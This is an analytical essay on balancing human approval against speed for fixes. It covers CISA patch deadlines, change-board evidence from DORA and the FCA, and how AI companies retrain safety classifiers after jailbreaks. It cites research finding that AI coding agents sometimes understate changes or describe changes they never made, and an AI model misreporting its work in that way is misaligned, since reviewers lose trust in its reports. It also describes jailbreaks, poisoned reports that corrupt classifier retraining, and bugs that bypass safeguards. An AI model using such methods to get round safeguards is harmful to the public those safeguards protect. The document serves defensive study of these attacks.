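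### A deadline that depends on the risk

If only a few flaws need a quick repair, an organisation can set a different deadline for each kind. CISA did this for US federal agencies in directive BOD 26-04 of June 2026. An earlier directive had given agencies 14 days to fix almost all recent flaws on the list of exploited flaws, and six months to fix almost all older ones.

Agencies now ask four yes-or-no questions about each flaw. Can outsiders reach the affected machine from the internet? Is the flaw on CISA's list? Could an attacker automate every step of the attack? Would the attacker gain total rather than partial control of the machine? CISA publishes the answers to all but the first, which depends on the agency's own network. The 16 possible combinations of answers lead to the following deadlines, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide to the directive by the security company Tenable.

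| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | On the list and giving total control |
| 3 days | Certain other high-risk flaws, such as an unlisted one that gives total control of an exposed machine through an attack that can run automatically |
| 14 days | Most other listed flaws and several high-risk unlisted ones |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as partial control of an unexposed machine through an automated attack |
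| Next major upgrade or rebuild | "No" to all four questions |

The directive shortens the deadline for fixing a recent flaw that attackers are using to take full control of machines from 14 days to three. It also tells agencies to leave some flaws open, possibly for years. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Because being on the list is one of the four factors, no flaw that CISA knows is under attack can fall into the group that can wait.

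The deadline for patching a flaw shortens immediately if CISA adds the flaw to its list. According to Inside Privacy, the deadline can lengthen if the agency running the affected machine takes it off the public internet. Disconnecting the machine can therefore allow more time for testing and sign-off, but the public loses any service it provided.

Under CISA's guidance for the most urgent repairs, staff are to collect evidence of a possible break-in before they patch, because data in a computer's memory disappear when it loses power. They are to finish both steps within 24 hours of the listing. This short delay has a purpose and a time limit, which most of the waits in the Australian spreadsheets lacked.

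It is uncertain whether agencies can keep to three days. They have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA and now works at runZero, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could manage it. According to CyberScoop, he also expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It adds that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

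The gap between attack and listing may be large. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 attackers used 61 of the newly exploited flaws against them. CISA's list included 12 of the 61 by the time Garrity wrote. VulnCheck has a reason to point this out because it offers a rival list. Still, an agency that relied on CISA's list alone would have treated the other 49 as unexploited.

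All four questions concern the danger of leaving the flaw open. The answers help estimate the daily loss from waiting in the break-even formula, but not the chance that the patch is faulty or the damage a faulty patch would do. If the four answers match, a server that only hosts a web page gets the same deadline as one that an agency can't do without for an hour. CISA handles the difference through exceptions, and agencies that face severe difficulty with a particular patch are to contact it. Otherwise, any sign-off has to happen before the deadline, so a manager who is away for a long weekend needs a deputy who can approve the patch.

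### From patches to jailbreaks

Some of this applies directly to AI systems, because deployed models run on ordinary software. Garrity counted 28 newly exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. In attacks on LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, intruders stole credentials and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Such flaws have CVE numbers and patches, and companies that run these tools have the same reasons to patch quickly or wait as companies that run other software.

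The comparison holds less well for the model itself and its safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can update it centrally, without waiting for thousands of customers to install anything, agree on a maintenance window or restart their servers. This largely removes the causes of much of the delay in the Australian study, so the 43-day median is a poor guide to how fast an AI company can correct a safety classifier. It also means that waiting for human approval makes up a larger share of the remaining delay.

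A published software patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use that knowledge against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Central updating also removes this risk, because every user has the new version once an AI company finishes updating a hosted classifier. But a bad update is more dangerous for the same reason, since it affects every user unless the company releases it in stages. None of this applies to models whose weights people have downloaded, because the developer can publish a safer version but can't replace the copies already in circulation.

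The biggest difference between software flaws and jailbreaks is how completely they can be fixed. A software flaw is usually a specific mistake in specific code, and a good patch removes it. Li and Paxson found that some patches leave part of the flaw in place, but an engineer can normally say on which day it was gone. A new classifier usually only makes a jailbreak work less often. It may block the posted wording and nine variations of it but miss a tenth. The exposure window then has no clear end, and jailbreaks have no equivalent of the "26% fully fixed" figure.

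Waiting does less harm when the fix is incomplete. If the Friday classifier would stop only 70% of attempts, each day of delay adds 70% of the daily loss, and the break-even for sign-off rises from about 14 hours to about 21. The company would still be wrong to wait until Monday. It also shouldn't treat the release as the end of the incident, because attackers will keep rewording the request.

The low rate of exploitation is also less reassuring for jailbreaks. Many entries in the CVE catalogue describe a weakness that nobody has yet turned into a working attack, which can take skill and time. A jailbreak posted on a forum is already a working attack that anyone can use by copying the text. A jailbreak that the company's own testers found, and that nobody outside knows about, is closer to an ordinary unexploited flaw, and a few days of review may do no harm.

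## What change boards catch: the DORA surveys and the FCA's review of a million changes

The break-even formula depends heavily on r, the share of harmful changes that only sign-off catches. Most of the evidence on r concerns change boards, and people who argue about them usually cite DORA's surveys of software teams or a British regulator's review of changes at financial firms.

### Four ways to approve a change

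The best-known finding comes from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, whose research grew into DORA. It draws on about 23,000 survey responses from more than 2,000 organisations between 2014 and 2017. The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample was not a random one of the industry. Respondents reported which of four approval arrangements their team used.

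| Arrangement | Delivery performance |
|---|---|
| Someone outside the team, such as a manager or a board, approves every change | Lower |
| Only high-risk changes, such as changes to a database, need approval | No link |
| Colleagues review each other's changes | Higher |
| No approval process | Higher |

"Delivery performance" here combines how quickly a finished change goes live, how often the team releases and how fast it restores service after a failure, so the table is mostly about speed. On safety, Forsgren and colleagues found no correlation between external approval and the change failure rate. Since external approval slowed teams down and didn't seem to prevent failures, they called it "worse than having no change approval process at all."

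In 2019, DORA again found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. It also found that teams did better when they clearly understood how a change gets from "submitted" to "accepted", even if the formal process stayed in place. Some of the delay that people blame on boards may therefore come from teams not knowing what the board wants.

### Why boards might work and still show no correlation

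Boards may be more common where changes are more dangerous. DORA warns that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. Suppose 8% of changes at a bank with old, tangled systems would fail without a board, and its board prevents half of those failures. At a young web company with no board, 4% fail. Researchers who surveyed both would find a 4% failure rate at each and report no correlation between boards and failures, although the board had halved the bank's failures. The bias could also run the other way. If cautious, well-funded firms are the ones that set up boards, their other strengths could hide harm that the boards do.

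The finding about speed is more convincing, because waiting for a meeting takes time. But the bank in this example would probably release slowly even without a board, so the surveys may overstate how much the board slows it down.

The surveys also measure failure crudely. *Accelerate* reports change failure rates in wide bands, the lowest being 0 to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 4% to 2% would leave its organisation in the same band. The same people reported both the failures and the approval process, and someone who resents the board may describe both more negatively. The rate also counts a brief glitch the same as a week-long outage, so a board that stopped only the worst change of the year would barely lower it.

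*The New Change Management*, by the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, found that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, meaning that systems were up more of the time. Sending every change to a board, however, showed no correlation with availability, business results or the change failure rate. A good process for managing changes may therefore help even if sending every change to a board doesn't. But staff may have judged their process effective because their systems rarely went down.

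Forrester objects to using *Accelerate* as proof against change management because the book compares centralised with decentralised approval without addressing whether a process should exist at all. That is only partly right, since one of the four groups compared had no approval process and did well. However, change management also includes keeping records, warning other teams and planning how to undo a change, which a team can do without anyone's approval.

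### A million changes at financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in Britain. In February 2021 it published a review of more than a million changes that a sample of firms had made to live systems in 2019. Unlike DORA, the FCA had the firms' records of changes and incidents, which it supplemented with questionnaires and workshops.

According to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.6% of changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for changes that firms classed as major and 1.5% for emergency changes. The FCA counted 13,767 incidents, which is 1.6% of about 860,000 changes, not the full million, so it presumably calculated the rate from part of its data. Out-Law also reports that 14% of the incidents affected customers, around 80 per firm, which implies a sample of about two dozen firms. That is very few for comparing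 ways of running a firm, although a million changes is plenty for comparing types of change.

A failed change also tends to do more damage than other faults. *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, quotes the FCA's finding that changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of the high-severity ones. So B, the formula's term for the loss when a harmful change goes live, can be large even when failures are rare.

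Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board didn't reject a single change all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions" about boards as a safeguard (quoted in Johnston's *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, 2021). Johnston goes much further and calls boards "risk theatre", but he was writing for Kosli, which sells automated compliance checks. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) refers to "rubber-stamping" and adds that the firms probably rated their own ability to assess risk too highly.

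### What an approval rate reveals about r

A high approval rate doesn't prove that boards are useless. If about 4% of major changes would cause an incident, a board with perfect judgement would still approve the other 96%.

The figures limit the share of harmful changes that boards can have caught by rejecting them. Suppose a board approves 90 of 100 proposed major changes. At the FCA's rate of 3.8%, three or four of the 90 cause incidents. The board caught about three-quarters of the harmful changes if all ten it rejected would also have caused incidents, but if all ten were harmless, it caught none and held up ten good changes. A 90% approval rate therefore doesn't show whether a board catches most harmful changes or none. At 99% approval, the maximum share it can have caught drops to about a fifth, and at 100% it is zero.

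The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. The average firm made 35,000 changes in 2019, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*. Out-Law reports 2,600 incidents from major changes. At an incident rate of 3.8%, that implies about 68,000 major changes, or 8% of the total. An average firm would therefore have made about 2,800 major changes and had about 100 incidents from them. If its board rejected nothing, rejection prevented none of those incidents. Boards may have rejected nothing partly because of the volume, since a board that considered all 2,800 changes in a two-hour weekly meeting would have had just over two minutes for each.

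Boards can also prevent failures without rejecting changes. An engineer who expects questions may test more carefully or drop a weak proposal, and a board may approve a change on condition that its author adds a recovery plan. Neither effect would appear in the FCA's count of rejections. In the formula, the engineer's caution lowers p, the chance that a change is harmful, and so makes the gate look less useful than it is.

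According to Simmons & Simmons, the FCA suggested that boards might act more like "flight control" than a check on quality. That could be useful, because Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021), in *Implementing Technology Change*, report that the most consistent threat to a successful change was dependence on other projects. A scheduler who keeps two such changes apart can prevent an incident while approving both. An AI company has a similar problem if one team changes the safety classifier on the same day another edits the system prompt, because engineers may not be able to tell which change caused a sudden rise in refusals. But a shared calendar could keep most changes apart, and it would let an urgent repair go ahead without waiting for the next board meeting.

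### Emergency changes and long-established rules

Emergency changes failed slightly less often than changes in general, although HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) points out that they may go live without the usual checks. The FCA didn't know the reason, but suggested that people may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident may already be open when the change goes in. In the second case, some firms may have logged a failed repair under the incident it was meant to fix, which would make emergency changes look safer than they were. Emergency changes may also be smaller, and less can go wrong when restarting a service or restoring an old setting than in a major upgrade. The gap between 1.5% and 3.8% therefore doesn't measure the effect of review.

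Still, a failure rate of 1.5% weakens the argument that a hurried repair is bound to be reckless. That rate would be surprisingly low if skipping the usual checks had been disastrous, even for small changes made by alert people. Workshop participants recommended expert review for emergency changes, which requires one available person who knows the system and avoids the wait for a committee. In the Friday case, that person would be a classifier engineer other than the author.

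The FCA's strongest evidence in favour of control is that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from change. "Governance" covers much more than a board, including who is responsible for a system and how a firm tracks risk. The finding is also only a correlation, like DORA's, and calls for the same caution. A firm may have new arrangements because it has just had a bad outage or merged with another firm, and either could raise its failure rate whatever rules it adopts. Moyle and colleagues note that many of the factors behind success occurred together. For example, firms that changed their systems more often also used more cloud computing and less old technology. With about two dozen firms, nobody can separate these influences reliably.

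Regulation Tomorrow (2021) reports that the FCA also found higher success rates at firms that released smaller changes more often. This agrees with DORA's warning about large batches. The FCA linked heavy reliance on manual review, among other practices, to failure, but it also saw drawbacks in automation.

### A change that skipped the board

On 28 April 2022, staff at Swedbank, Sweden's largest bank by number of customers, changed one of its most important systems to comply with new EU sanctions. Someone entered a wrong setting. The error stopped about 1.7 million deposits. Almost 960,000 customers saw incorrect balances, and many appeared to be missing money. About 160,000 customers could not make payments. The bank took until 4 May to fix all the technical faults.

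Swedbank's rules required its change board to approve the change, but nobody asked it to. Staff also made no formal request, risk assessment or recovery plan, according to *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), the decision by Sweden's regulator, Finansinspektionen. The system's supplier had earlier expressed uncertainty about the change, and Swedbank didn't tell the supplier it was going ahead. The regulator fined the bank 850 million kronor for lacking controls that would have caught the breach of its own rules.

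The board may not have noticed the wrong setting, because members who read a summary of a change don't normally check each value that an engineer will type in. But its job included asking what would happen to online and mobile banking if the change failed, whether the timing put salary payments at risk, and what staff had done to limit the damage. Those questions might have produced a recovery plan or revealed the supplier's doubts. Swedbank thought ignoring the process had probably slowed its analysis of the fault and made the effects worse. A board can therefore reduce B even when it misses the error, and r doesn't include that effect.

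Waiting for a board meeting would also have done very little harm, because the information that the sanctions rules required wasn't due until 27 May, four weeks after the bank made the change. Delay is much more harmful in the case of the Friday jailbreak. But one failure can't show how often boards succeed, and boards presumably approved many of the major changes that caused incidents in the FCA's data.

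### More changes for the same reviewers

These studies mostly describe code that people wrote. AI now produces many more changes for reviewers to keep up with. Spotify's engineers more than doubled the number of changes they merge each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company reviewed its testing and rollback capacity as a result. CircleCI, which sells automated testing, reports in its newsletter *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026) that builds had become more reliable by August 2026 but most teams still weren't delivering faster. It blames review and integration, which haven't become easier to nearly the same extent as starting a change.

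In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which draws on nearly 5,000 responses, people who relied more on AI reported faster delivery but less stable releases. In 2024 DORA had estimated that instability rose by 7.2% for every 25% increase in AI adoption. DORA found no sign that AI adoption reduced the damage from instability when it tested some engineers' argument that speed makes up for instability by letting teams repair faults faster. The results are self-reported correlations, like those in *Accelerate*, but they suggest that p may be rising as reviewers have less time for each change.

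DORA recommends speeding up review. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2023) found that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance, and *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) lists code review among the bottlenecks engineering leaders have to overcome. Neither finding shows how many faults a faster review catches, since a review can be quick because the change is small and the reviewer knows the code, or because the reviewer hardly looked at it.

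*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and most of the rest had been reviewed only by other AI agents. People took part in reviewing 5,350 of the changes, or about 16%. The true share reviewed by people may be higher, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

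Written summaries can also mislead the approvers who rely on them. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents sometimes understate what they changed or describe changes they never made. Only 1.7% of the pull requests had serious mismatches, and those took 3.5 times as long to merge, perhaps because reviewers noticed that something was wrong. A board member with two minutes and only a summary probably can't find such a mismatch the way a colleague who opens the code can.

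### How to measure r

DORA recommends tracking how many changes need manual approval and how long they wait for it. These figures help estimate D, the delay, but don't measure what reviewers catch.

The easiest way to estimate r is to keep better records. When a reviewer stops a change or sends it back, someone would record the fault and whether the automated tests had missed it. They would also record whether a reviewer had approved each change that goes wrong after release. If reviewers stopped six harmful changes that had passed the tests and missed 14 others, r is 6 out of 20, or 30%. It is hard to tell whether a rejected change would have done harm, because reviewers tend to believe that their objections were right. For an AI system, engineers could run some rejected versions in shadow deployment to see what they do.

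A company could also plant faults by preparing changes with known defects that the automated tests miss, mixing them with real changes and counting how many of the faulty ones reviewers stop. Someone would have to make sure that none of the planted changes went live. For a safety classifier, the planted version might work well on every standard test but miss dangerous requests in one less common language. Planting faults could also show whether reviewers recognise the rare catastrophic change, but the result would apply only to the kinds of fault that the company thought of planting.

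The most convincing test would be an experiment in which the company chose at random which changes to send to the board and which to release without it, then compared the harm. But if 3.8% of unreviewed changes caused incidents and a board cut that by 30%, the company would need about 3,800 changes in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more than two years of major changes at the FCA's average firm, and an AI company that updates its main model five times a year could never run such a trial on model updates. It could perhaps run one on small changes to prompts, where a mistake is easier to undo, but the result might not hold for larger changes.

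No AI company appears to have published an estimate of r for changes to its models, prompts or classifiers. The public has only a few cases to go on. Human reviewers missed the Claude Code bug of March 2026. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, so their doubts don't count towards r. These cases probably make review look worse than it is, because companies have more reason to explain failures that became public than to describe bad changes that a reviewer quietly stopped. An AI company's own records could have the opposite bias. If a change makes a model slightly more willing to help with something dangerous, nobody may ever trace the harm back to it, and the reviewer who approved it will seem to have made no mistake.

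## Updating a safety classifier after a jailbreak

At least two companies have described how they update a safety classifier after a jailbreak. Their accounts show how quickly a fix can be ready and at what points a person could notice a flaw in it.

### From a report to a new classifier

An update begins when someone finds a prompt that got past the safeguards. This may be a customer, an outside researcher rewarded for reporting flaws, or a company that watches public forums for the developer. Developers can also find these prompts by running slower, more thorough classifiers over conversations after the model has answered.

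An engineer then has to find out which part of the system failed, because retraining helps only if the classifier misjudged the request. In one round of red-teaming (attempts by invited testers to break a system's safeguards), a tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to a programming error. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but the system kept sending up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after each flag, so retraining the classifier would not have fixed the problem.

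If the classifier is at fault, a language model applies the reported prompt's approach to many other harmful requests, because training on a single example teaches a classifier little beyond that example. The engineers also need harmless requests that resemble the attack, or the classifier may learn to block a writing style instead of harmful content. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a classifier that screens its clients' AI systems. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on real traffic involving one new style of jailbreak. The original version caught 97% of the harmful requests but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After an update that trained it on both harmful and harmless requests, it caught 98% and blocked under 2%, respectively.

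Engineers retrain the classifier on a mixture of new and old examples. They also set the blocking threshold again, because retraining shifts the classifier's scores. Then they test for missed attacks and false alarms. Both tests are essential. A company that tested only for missed attacks would have released a prototype built by Sharma and colleagues, which withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

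### What a classifier can learn from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of their release, so the team studied how much a defence could learn from the first few successful attacks instead of trying to build one that nobody could break.

The researchers used six types of jailbreak against three language models, each with a classifier screening its inputs. For each type, another model tried 1,000 times to write variations on the observed attacks. The researchers compared five ways of using these variations, including retraining the classifier and having a model write text-matching rules. They tested each defence on new attacks of the same types and, to simulate attackers who adapt, on altered versions it had not seen.

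Retraining worked best. After the classifier had seen one example of each attack type, the success rate fell more than 240-fold for attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold for the altered versions. Retraining without the variations was much less effective, leaving an average success rate of 12% across both groups, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Text-matching rules also did well on the original types but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones.

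Both results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers used a fixed set of altered versions, whereas a real attacker can keep rewording a request until the new classifier allows it. The false-alarm rate barely rose, but the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because it had adjusted to that collection.

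They also say that a fast response is a suitable defence only if the developer notices the jailbreak early and releases the fix quickly, and if each failure does limited harm. If a single dangerous answer can cause a disaster, even a three-hour repair may come too late.

### Hours to build, sometimes days to release

Anthropic uses this method for the classifiers that stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial in which staff split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an earlier and a later half. They trained a classifier on variations of the earlier prompts, and the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date makes this a fairer test than splitting at random, because the later prompts could include ideas nobody had tried before. But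 the red-teamers wrote those prompts to attack an older classifier and had no chance to work around the new one.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one to two hours. Anthropic adds that deploying it in production could take longer, "days in some cases". The company does not say how much of that time was human approval. Some of it may have been engineering work, such as installing the classifier on many servers or watching it on a small share of traffic. A two-day deployment would make up about 95% of the time between starting to build the fix and having it live. A company in that position might save far more time by finding out what delays deployment than by training the classifier faster.

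The response plan in the same document allows more time than the trial needed. It lists one to ten days as the usual time to adjust a classifier, and weeks to months for attacks that require a new kind of defence.

Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. Suppose its target is 10 percent, or about 36 days a year. If each jailbreak works for three days before it is fixed, the company can have 12 a year without exceeding the target. If approval adds two days to each fix, the limit drops to seven.

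Whether one day in ten is safe enough depends on how long an attacker needs. Anthropic assumes an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would therefore keep losing access. The company admits it is unsure about this, because an attacker might get a usable plan quickly and carry it out without further help. One open day could be enough for that attacker, and a two-day wait for approval would do much more harm than the target implies.

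Sangfor's figures cover adapting the classifier to a new threat, a step that Anthropic's figures leave out. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on this for each threat. Since April 2026, software has done most of it.

| Stage | Anthropic (2025) | Sangfor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the problem and preparing examples | Not stated | About 2 hours of staff time |
| Writing variations and training | 30–40 minutes | About 14 hours, or 22 with an extra round of training |
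| Evaluation | 1–2 hours | Not stated separately |
| Release | Sometimes days | Not stated |

The comparison is weak evidence of which company is faster, because the classifiers, the computers and the amount of checking differ. It does show that people at Sangfor work mainly at the start of the process, when they confirm that a threat is real and supply at least 30 examples of it. The new version then gets a score out of 100, which both missed attacks and false alarms lower. Software releases the version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and its score on any earlier threat drops by no more than 5 points. If the update for a threat fails twice, the threat goes back to staff. This happened with one of the 15 threats that arose between April and June 2026.

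Sangfor may also still have a person at the end of the process. Ming and colleagues write that the pace now depends on how quickly new threats appear and "clear release review", but they don't say who does that review or how long it takes.

Having people at the start also helps with threats that software doesn't detect. The team compared their system with *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which retrains a classifier when incoming requests look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never adapted to two of the new threats, both kinds of misinformation, because they were written in ordinary language and didn't look unusual.

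### Retraining a classifier on its own labels

A company could go further and let a classifier retrain itself every week on whatever traffic arrives, without human confirmation. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* on about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data, using labels that people had checked. When they left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A company that never updates its classifier therefore becomes more exposed even if nobody reports a jailbreak.

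The team then had the detector label each week's requests as jailbreaks or harmless, and retrained it on all the labels collected so far without correcting its mistakes. Over the whole period, the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Retraining with correct labels for every request gave the same result.

Training the detector on its own guesses worked, which is surprising because the detector should also have learned its own errors. It worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. Most of one week's attacks were similar enough to the previous week's for the detector to recognise them, including those with a new feature or two. The new features entered the training data with the right label, and by the time they were common the detector had learned them.

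When the team labelled only the first week instead of the first month, self-training made the detector worse than leaving it alone. The self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained and 99.8% for one retrained on correct labels. Sudden change was a much bigger problem. The team also tested two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data, and the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers.

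A separate monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts by checking whether the jailbreak also made the model answer other harmful requests, but it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless requests. Piet and colleagues suggest it may be better suited to alerting human analysts than to retraining a classifier automatically.

The slow change was also observed in a particular group of people. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for their favourites, and the researchers used the votes to simulate which ones people would copy each day. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. An attacker who knows that a classifier is trained on its traffic has a reason to change tactics abruptly, or to send it material that trains it to make mistakes.

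### Poisoned reports

The same danger arises when a company retrains a classifier on reported jailbreaks, because anyone can send a report. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) showed that a few planted reports can make the retrained classifier block harmless users or miss real attacks, while its other behaviour looks normal.

The risk of poisoning is the best argument for keeping a person in the process. Ordinary tests are weak against poisoning because they measure typical behaviour, which a careful attacker would leave intact. A person is most useful before the language model writes variations, when there may be only about 30 examples to read. Afterwards there may be thousands, and one bad report may have influenced many of them. Ming and colleagues say they keep human confirmation because it makes their system hard to poison.

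An analyst can still miss a well-disguised report. The company can reduce the damage by limiting each sender's share of the training data and giving less weight to senders with no history of honest reports. If the company discovers poisoning later, having a clean version to return to also helps. Sangfor trains each new version from the same base model instead of from the previous version, so staff can discard a bad update without carrying its effects forward. They would also have to remove the bad examples from the accumulated training data, or the next version would learn from them again.

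### Learning only the last attack

A classifier may learn to block the reported jailbreak and its variations but nothing else. A test can miss this failure if the same language model wrote both the training examples and the test examples, because the two sets will probably be similar. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may overfit the classifier to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular red-teaming by people as well.

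Red-teaming is too slow to complete before an urgent release. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. A company that required that much testing before each release would leave the known jailbreak open for days while it looked for unknown ones. It makes more sense to release the fix and red-team it afterwards. Before the release, engineers can set aside some real attacks of the same type and test the classifier on those.

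Some jailbreaks also call for more than another round of training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers found a universal jailbreak and Anthropic restructured the safeguard to address the underlying weakness instead of only patching that one attack. An experienced reviewer could recognise the need for such a change after seeing, for instance, a third similar repair in a month. That judgement is valuable, but the reviewer can make it while the third repair is already protecting users.

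### Blocking more legitimate users

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, retraining raised the share of harmless questions the classifier blocked in one advanced biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought adding more harmless biology examples to the training data would probably reduce the problem.

A limit on the overall refusal rate would not catch an increase like this. If one request in a thousand is an advanced biology question, the extra refusals add less than 0.004 percentage points to the overall rate, but the classifier refuses about one more of every 28 questions the biologists ask. The release test therefore needs separate limits for the groups each classifier is most likely to affect.

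Test sets can also be too small. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 real conversations. In a sample that size, a classifier that wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests would refuse two or three, and one that refuses twice as many would refuse five, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. In a million requests, the counts would be about 500 and 1,000, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A busy service can collect a million requests quickly by running the new classifier in shadow deployment on live traffic.

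Live traffic is unlabeled, though. A shadow deployment can show that the new classifier would block 500 requests the old one allowed, but not how many were dangerous. A reviewer who reads a hundred of those requests can find out whether they came mostly from attackers or from nursing students. This takes an hour or two and is probably the most useful thing a reviewer can do late in the process.

### Losing older protection

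A classifier can get worse at recognising old attacks as it learns a new one. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) treats this as a well-known problem with repeatedly retraining one shared model, but it doesn't always happen. AdaptiveGuard learned some attacks in only two training steps, and its developers found that it kept its earlier knowledge. Sangfor retrains its classifier on examples of every threat so far, and the classifier scored 96.7 on the first new threat just after learning it and 96.2 five updates later.

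A reviewer has almost no chance of seeing directly that an update has made the classifier worse at catching older attacks. The classifier's weights are unreadable, and the new training examples look fine because they don't include those attacks. Only a test on the older attacks can reveal the problem.

Sangfor's test compares each version with the one before it and allows a drop of up to 5 points. A classifier that lost 4 points on the same earlier threat in each of six updates would pass every time and end up 24 points worse on that threat. No such decline happened in the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe, but a company could rule it out by also comparing each version's score with the best so far.

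If an update blocks the new jailbreak but no longer blocks an older one, it loosens the safeguard for anyone who still has the older one. A classifier repair therefore counts as a tightening change only if tests show that the classifier still blocks older attacks.

Engineers could run the old and new classifiers together for a while and refuse any request that either one would block. The update then couldn't weaken existing protection, but the company would pay for more computing and users would face false alarms from both classifiers. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* proposes a similar approach, in which developers leave the existing classifiers unchanged and train a separate one for each new threat, and a router sends each request to the relevant classifier. Training for a new threat wouldn't weaken the old classifiers, but a change to the router could still send a request to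 the wrong one.

### Bugs that act as jailbreaks

Even a perfect classifier gives no protection if the system around it is broken. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs could work as effective jailbreaks, and concluded that developers need to test the complete system end to end. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic treats an outage in which the classifiers stop working but the model keeps answering harmful requests as somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, but worse.

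Every update can introduce such a bug, because engineers have to connect a new classifier to a running service. In the two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a low-compute check reads the model's internal signals on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. If engineers retrained only the stronger classifier, and the first check did not pass the jailbreak on, the update would not stop the jailbreak. The new classifier would still get excellent scores when tested separately. To find the fault, engineers would have to send the reported jailbreak through the whole system, which takes minutes.

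### Where a reviewer can help

The risks differ in how much a person can see, and when.

| Risk | What a reviewer could see | What requires a test |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned reports | Odd examples or doubtful senders, before a model writes variations | Unexpected errors on particular subjects, if the test covers them |
| Learning only the last attack | Repeated repairs of the same weakness | Success rates on unseen attacks |
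| Blocked legitimate users | Whether newly blocked requests were harmless | How many there are, and which groups they affect |
| Loss of older protection | Almost nothing | Scores on every earlier type of attack |
| Infrastructure bugs | Sometimes a mistake in the code or settings | Whether the whole system blocks the reported jailbreak |

A manager who receives only a page of test scores can confirm that the scores meet the limits, but so can software. The manager might also notice that a test is missing, such as one for a language in which the company has just launched its service. But that is a fault in the test plan, and someone could find it when no jailbreak is spreading.

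The useful human checks can happen during time that the update needs anyway. In the Friday case, an on-call engineer could read the reports before training begins, since a poisoned report does most of its damage from then on. If Anthropic's 2025 timings applied, the new classifier would be ready about half an hour later. While the tests ran for the next hour or two, the engineer could read a sample of the requests that only the new version blocks, then sign off at about the time the tests finished. Approval would add little more than the minutes spent reading the reports. If the sample were full of harmless requests, such as chemistry homework, the engineer could hold the update back on Saturday afternoon, with a much better reason than a manager would have on Monday.

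## Behaviour changes that reached users: ChatGPT in April 2025 and Grok in 2025

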